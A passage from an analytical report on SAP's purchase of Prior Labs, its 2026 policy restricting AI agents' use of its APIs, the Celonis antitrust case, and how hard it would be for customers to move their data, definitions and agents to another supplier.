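Companies can buy a commercial licence for TabPFN-3.5 without being SAP customers. Prior Labs offers the model through its own online service, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and SAP AI Core, and can install it on a customer's machines. The Plus and Thinking versions are available only commercially. Prior Labs keeps their details secret, so outside researchers can measure how well they predict but can't examine how they work.

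### How independent Prior Labs is

When it completed the purchase, SAP said Prior Labs would "continue to operate as an independent entity". It did not say who appoints the managers, approves the budget or decides whether to release the next model's weights.

Prior Labs is a GmbH, a German limited company, and SAP owns all of it. Under German law, the owners of a GmbH can give its managing directors binding instructions and can normally dismiss them at any time. So although Prior Labs is a separate legal entity, it is not independent of SAP in the ordinary sense.

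Customers and researchers probably couldn't enforce SAP's statement, because it is a press announcement, not a contract with them. The founders might be able to enforce it if their sale agreement guarantees them certain freedoms, but SAP hasn't published the agreement. The German competition authority cleared the deal in the first stage of its review, when it can't attach conditions.

The researchers have some informal power because SAP bought Prior Labs largely for its team, and experts in tabular models could find work elsewhere if SAP stopped them from publishing. Prior Labs released downloadable weights for TabPFN-3.5 two months after the deal closed, which is a good sign. But SAP may be less willing to share a future model that gives its own products a clear advantage.

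### SAP's rules for AI agents

On 27 April, a week before it announced the two deals, SAP (2026) published a policy on the use of its APIs. The policy forbids connecting the APIs to AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except through routes that SAP has endorsed for that purpose. The same rule applies to large-scale copying of data. SAP may slow, suspend or end the access of anyone who breaks the policy, and customers may not use their own code or another company's service to get around it.

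An ordinary program that fetches new invoices every night follows steps a developer fixed in advance, so the rule on agents doesn't affect it. An agent told to find out why Hallam hasn't paid chooses its own steps. It might look up the invoice, then the delivery, then Hallam's credit limit. SAP restricts this kind of behaviour.

At SAP's Sapphire conference in May, chief customer officer Thomas Saueressig told Techzine that outside agents could access SAP's systems only by handing the work to one of its Joule agents. They would do this through Agent2Agent (A2A), a public standard for passing tasks between agents from different suppliers.

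TechCrunch reported in May that SAP had approved NVIDIA's NemoClaw. According to NVIDIA, SAP would offer NemoClaw inside Joule Studio as a blueprint for building agents. Agents that customers build there run on SAP's platform, so offering NemoClaw doesn't give other companies' agents a new way to access SAP's systems.

SAP relaxed its position within weeks. ASUG's *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), published by a users' group for SAP customers, reports on a briefing of 30 June at which SAP described further routes. SAP now approves routes more than particular agents:

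| Route | How it works | Who is responsible for security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joule agent | The agent uses SAP's own tools | Mostly SAP |
| A2A | An outside agent gives a task to a Joule agent | Shared |
| SAP's MCP Gateway | An outside agent uses tools that the customer has published | Shared |
| Another MCP server | An outside agent uses tools on a server that SAP doesn't run | The customer |
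| Direct calls to SAP's APIs | The agent chooses and makes the calls itself | Not allowed |

The fourth route is the most important change, because it doesn't require a Joule agent or SAP's gateway. In its technical guidance, SAP requires the server to check the identity of every caller and stay within SAP's limits on the number of requests. The server must also exchange the user's login for one that covers only the task at hand, so that an agent reading Hallam's invoices for a finance manager can't also change Hallam's bank details.

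These precautions are sensible, but another condition is circular because it requires customers to follow the API policy in full, and that policy forbids agents unless SAP has endorsed the route. The guidance itself presumably counts as the endorsement. SAP could withdraw it by editing a web page, so a company that plans to depend on this route should ask SAP to write the permission into its contract.

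### SAP's reasons and customers' objections

One of SAP's two main reasons for the policy is the load that agents put on its systems. An agent may try several interfaces before finding the right one, so checking 40 invoices might take it 1,000 calls, where a clerk would open 40 records. At the June briefing, Christof Momm, an SAP software architect, said that automated traffic had grown so sharply in some products that SAP had to slow down certain customers to protect others. Christian Klein, SAP's chief executive, defended such throttling in similar terms, according to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*.

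The problem is real, but it doesn't explain why SAP singles out agents, since other parts of the policy already let SAP limit the number of requests, whoever makes them. Some of SAP's evidence also seems to describe web crawlers rather than a customer's own agent. In slides for user groups, SAP (2026) describes bots that arrive in bursts matching the "training and grounding phases" of AI models.

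Security is a better reason for treating agents differently. Momm pointed to attacks on widely used AI software, including one on the LiteLLM package that affected SAP. SAP also warns that agents connected to raw interfaces may carry out the wrong transaction. A program with fixed steps can make mistakes too, but its developers can test those steps beforehand.

Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) set out customers' main objections in May. SAP had not defined "large-scale" copying, guaranteed that existing connections could continue, or committed to a pace for publishing new APIs. It had also made Joule Studio and running agents free until the end of 2026 but had not published prices for 2027. Forrester expects customers to build agents while it is free and then pay whatever SAP asks.

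SAP has answered some of this by saying that it will talk to customers before restricting them, that existing connections which use published APIs as documented can continue, and that there are "no automatic blocks". But the policy, which is part of SAP's official product documentation, contains no such assurance. When a participant at the June briefing pointed out the difference in tone, SAP replied that the policy sets the legal framework and the accompanying answers explain how to work within it. In a dispute, the policy would probably count for more than the answers.

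So far SAP has completely barred only one interface, ODP-RFC, which some companies use to copy ERP data into other systems. A security update of 9 June blocks that use, but customers can suspend the block until 31 December 2026 while they switch to a replacement. Forrester named two replacements, both of which SAP can meter and charge for. ASUG reports a third, a related interface called ODP over OData, which SAP has no current plans to restrict.

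Other vendors also control what agents do, but differently. According to CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI*, Salesforce mostly regulates what agents may do with the results, although it has also restricted outside AI tools' indexing of Slack messages. Microsoft checks agents at a gateway, which accepts agents built with other companies' tools. By October SAP was describing its approach in similar terms, with Herzig telling Tredger that SAP's agent gateway provides "full interoperability" and that customers can register agents from any supplier in its agent hub.

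### The Celonis lawsuit

A court case in California may determine how far SAP can restrict access to its customers' data. Celonis, a German company, sells process-mining software, which uses the records in an ERP system to work out how a company's processes actually run. It might show that invoices wait nine days for approval whenever a certain form is missing. SAP sells a competing product, Signavio.

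Celonis sued SAP in March 2025. It claims that SAP uses its dominant position in ERP software to restrict how customers can access their own data, driving them from Celonis to Signavio. SAP denies the claims and asked the court to dismiss them.

In October 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed some of Celonis's claims against SAP but let the main ones proceed, including monopolisation, unfair competition and false advertising (Scarcella, 2025, *Software giant SAP must face rival's antitrust lawsuit, US judge rules*). PEX Network's *Judge denies most of SAP’s motion to dismiss Celonis’s antitrust claims* stresses that the ruling didn't establish any facts. At this stage, a US judge decides only whether the claims would be valid if the accusations were true. Celonis can now demand SAP's internal documents on APIs and pricing.

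The most relevant claim for AI agents is that access to data in SAP's systems is a separate market from ERP software. If a jury agrees, it could find that SAP monopolises that market even though customers chose SAP's ERP software freely. In *Cracks in the Data Door*, Fenwick lawyers Albertson, Ensign and Ostrau expect the ruling to encourage similar claims against other large platforms. They read it as a warning to vendors that limit ways of extracting data, withdraw support from outside companies and combine these restrictions with aggressive pricing or bundling.

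The API policy has some of these features, but the case is an imperfect test of it. Celonis sued more than a year before SAP published the policy. Celonis's software copies records for analysis, whereas an agent may also change them. A court could accept SAP's security reasons for controlling changes and still reject its limits on copying.

SAP has agreed not to interfere with Celonis's data access until the case is over, and not to charge the affected customers extra, according to TechTarget's *SAP agrees to allow Celonis data access until case resolved*. The agreement doesn't protect other software companies. A jury will decide the case unless Celonis and SAP settle first, according to PEX Network.

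The legal news site ip fray, citing the magazine *WirtschaftsWoche*, reports that the German Federal Cartel Office was considering an investigation into other companies' access to data in SAP systems. That possible investigation is separate from the Office's clearance of the two purchases. The European Commission's formal investigation, opened in September 2025, concerns SAP's maintenance and support contracts rather than data access.

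### Do the deals make customers more dependent on SAP?

Forrester argues that they do. Its reasoning has four steps:

1. AI agents need definitions, access rules and records of where data came from, as well as the tables themselves.
2. SAP is gathering all of these in Business Data Cloud, for its own data and for data from elsewhere.
3. They are hard to move, so the more a company puts there, the more it costs to leave.
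4. SAP can therefore raise its prices for data, AI and governance.

The need for definitions is well founded, as the two figures for net revenue illustrate.

SAP still has to carry out most of its plan to gather them. As of October, it hadn't released the tool for defining business terms across SAP and non-SAP data. Companies can also decide how much of their non-SAP data to describe in SAP's catalog.

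SAP is likely to raise prices if leaving is expensive, but it already has the power to do so because companies that run their finances on SAP can't easily switch. The acquisitions matter to the extent that they extend this dependence to data and decisions outside the ERP system.

The main reply to Forrester is that open formats make it easier to leave SAP. If a company's tables are in Iceberg and its catalog is based on Polaris, another supplier's software can use both. Forrester accepts that open formats help, but does not accept that they remove the need for a single authority on the data.

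### What it would take to leave

Suppose the company whose invoices fill 1,000 Iceberg files wants another supplier to take over its data analysis and agents. It keeps SAP's ERP software, because replacing that would be a much larger project. It would have to move or replace the following:

| | What makes it easier | What remains to be done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tables | Many engines can read Iceberg | Copy the files if SAP's storage holds them, and keep exporting new ERP records |
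| Definitions | Dremio's views are SQL queries | Adapt the queries, and rebuild whatever exists only in the SAP Knowledge Graph |
| Access rules | Another Polaris catalog has the same kinds of permission | Translate and test the rules for any other catalog |
| Predictions | TabPFN keeps no model of the company | Connect to another provider |
| Agents | MCP and A2A are public standards | Rebuild agents made in Joule Studio, and use a route that SAP endorses |

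The existing tables are easy to move to a new catalog. If the files are in the company's own storage, they can stay there, and the new catalog only needs the location of the current metadata file. If they are in SAP's storage, copying all 128 GB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 17 minutes. Software then has to write new manifests, because the existing ones list the old file locations.

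New invoices are harder, because they start out in SAP's ERP system and the company needs to copy them every day. One of the main routes SAP recommends for large-scale data extraction is Business Data Cloud, the product the company is trying to leave. The company can use ODP over OData instead for as long as SAP permits it. The API policy doesn't override legal duties to let customers export their data or switch supplier, and the European Union's Data Act imposes such duties on cloud providers. These laws help a company get its data out when it leaves a service, but they may not guarantee a convenient daily feed to a competitor.

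Rewriting the definitions would probably take the most work. If the company has 200 and needs half a day to rewrite and check each one, that makes 100 working days. Mistakes are also hard to spot. If the new system leaves out the rule on credit notes, it will report net revenue of €30,050 instead of €29,050, and the higher figure won't look wrong.

Errors in access rules can do more damage. The new catalog needs its own rules, and one wrong entry could let an accounts clerk see the payroll. The company should test the new rules with a sample of real users before it switches over.

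The argument about dependence is weak for predictions, which are the easiest part to move. TabPFN makes each forecast from the rows it receives, so the company would not leave behind a model trained on its customers. The company can buy the same model from Amazon or Microsoft, or send the same rows to a competing model. It would need to replace only distilled models, each of which Prior Labs makes for a particular table.

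A company that replaces its Joule Studio agents with new ones built elsewhere can reuse the old agents' written instructions, which are only text, but Joule Studio's ready-made tools stay with SAP. MCP and A2A help the new agents communicate, but they don't transfer the old ones. The new agents would still need SAP's permission to reach the ERP system.

Open formats therefore make leaving easier, but mainly for the tables, which would not have been the most expensive part anyway. Forrester is right about definitions and agents, but much of this dependence would exist without the two deals. Companies that build on Databricks or an independent Dremio also have to rewrite their definitions when they leave, and SAP's API policy would apply even if it had bought neither company. The Dremio deal may add to the dependence by bringing more data from outside SAP under SAP's definitions and rules,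 while the Prior Labs deal adds very little.

Herzig conceded to Tredger in October that tailoring an AI application closely to one model brings some lock-in, but said switching is still practical for companies that keep their applications fairly generic. Companies can keep their definitions portable too. For example, a company can store its formula for net revenue as plain SQL in its own files and load it into Business Data Cloud from there, so that it has a readable copy to take elsewhere. Forrester also advises customers to agree a ceiling on 2027 prices before they renew and while SAP still wants them to try its agents for free.
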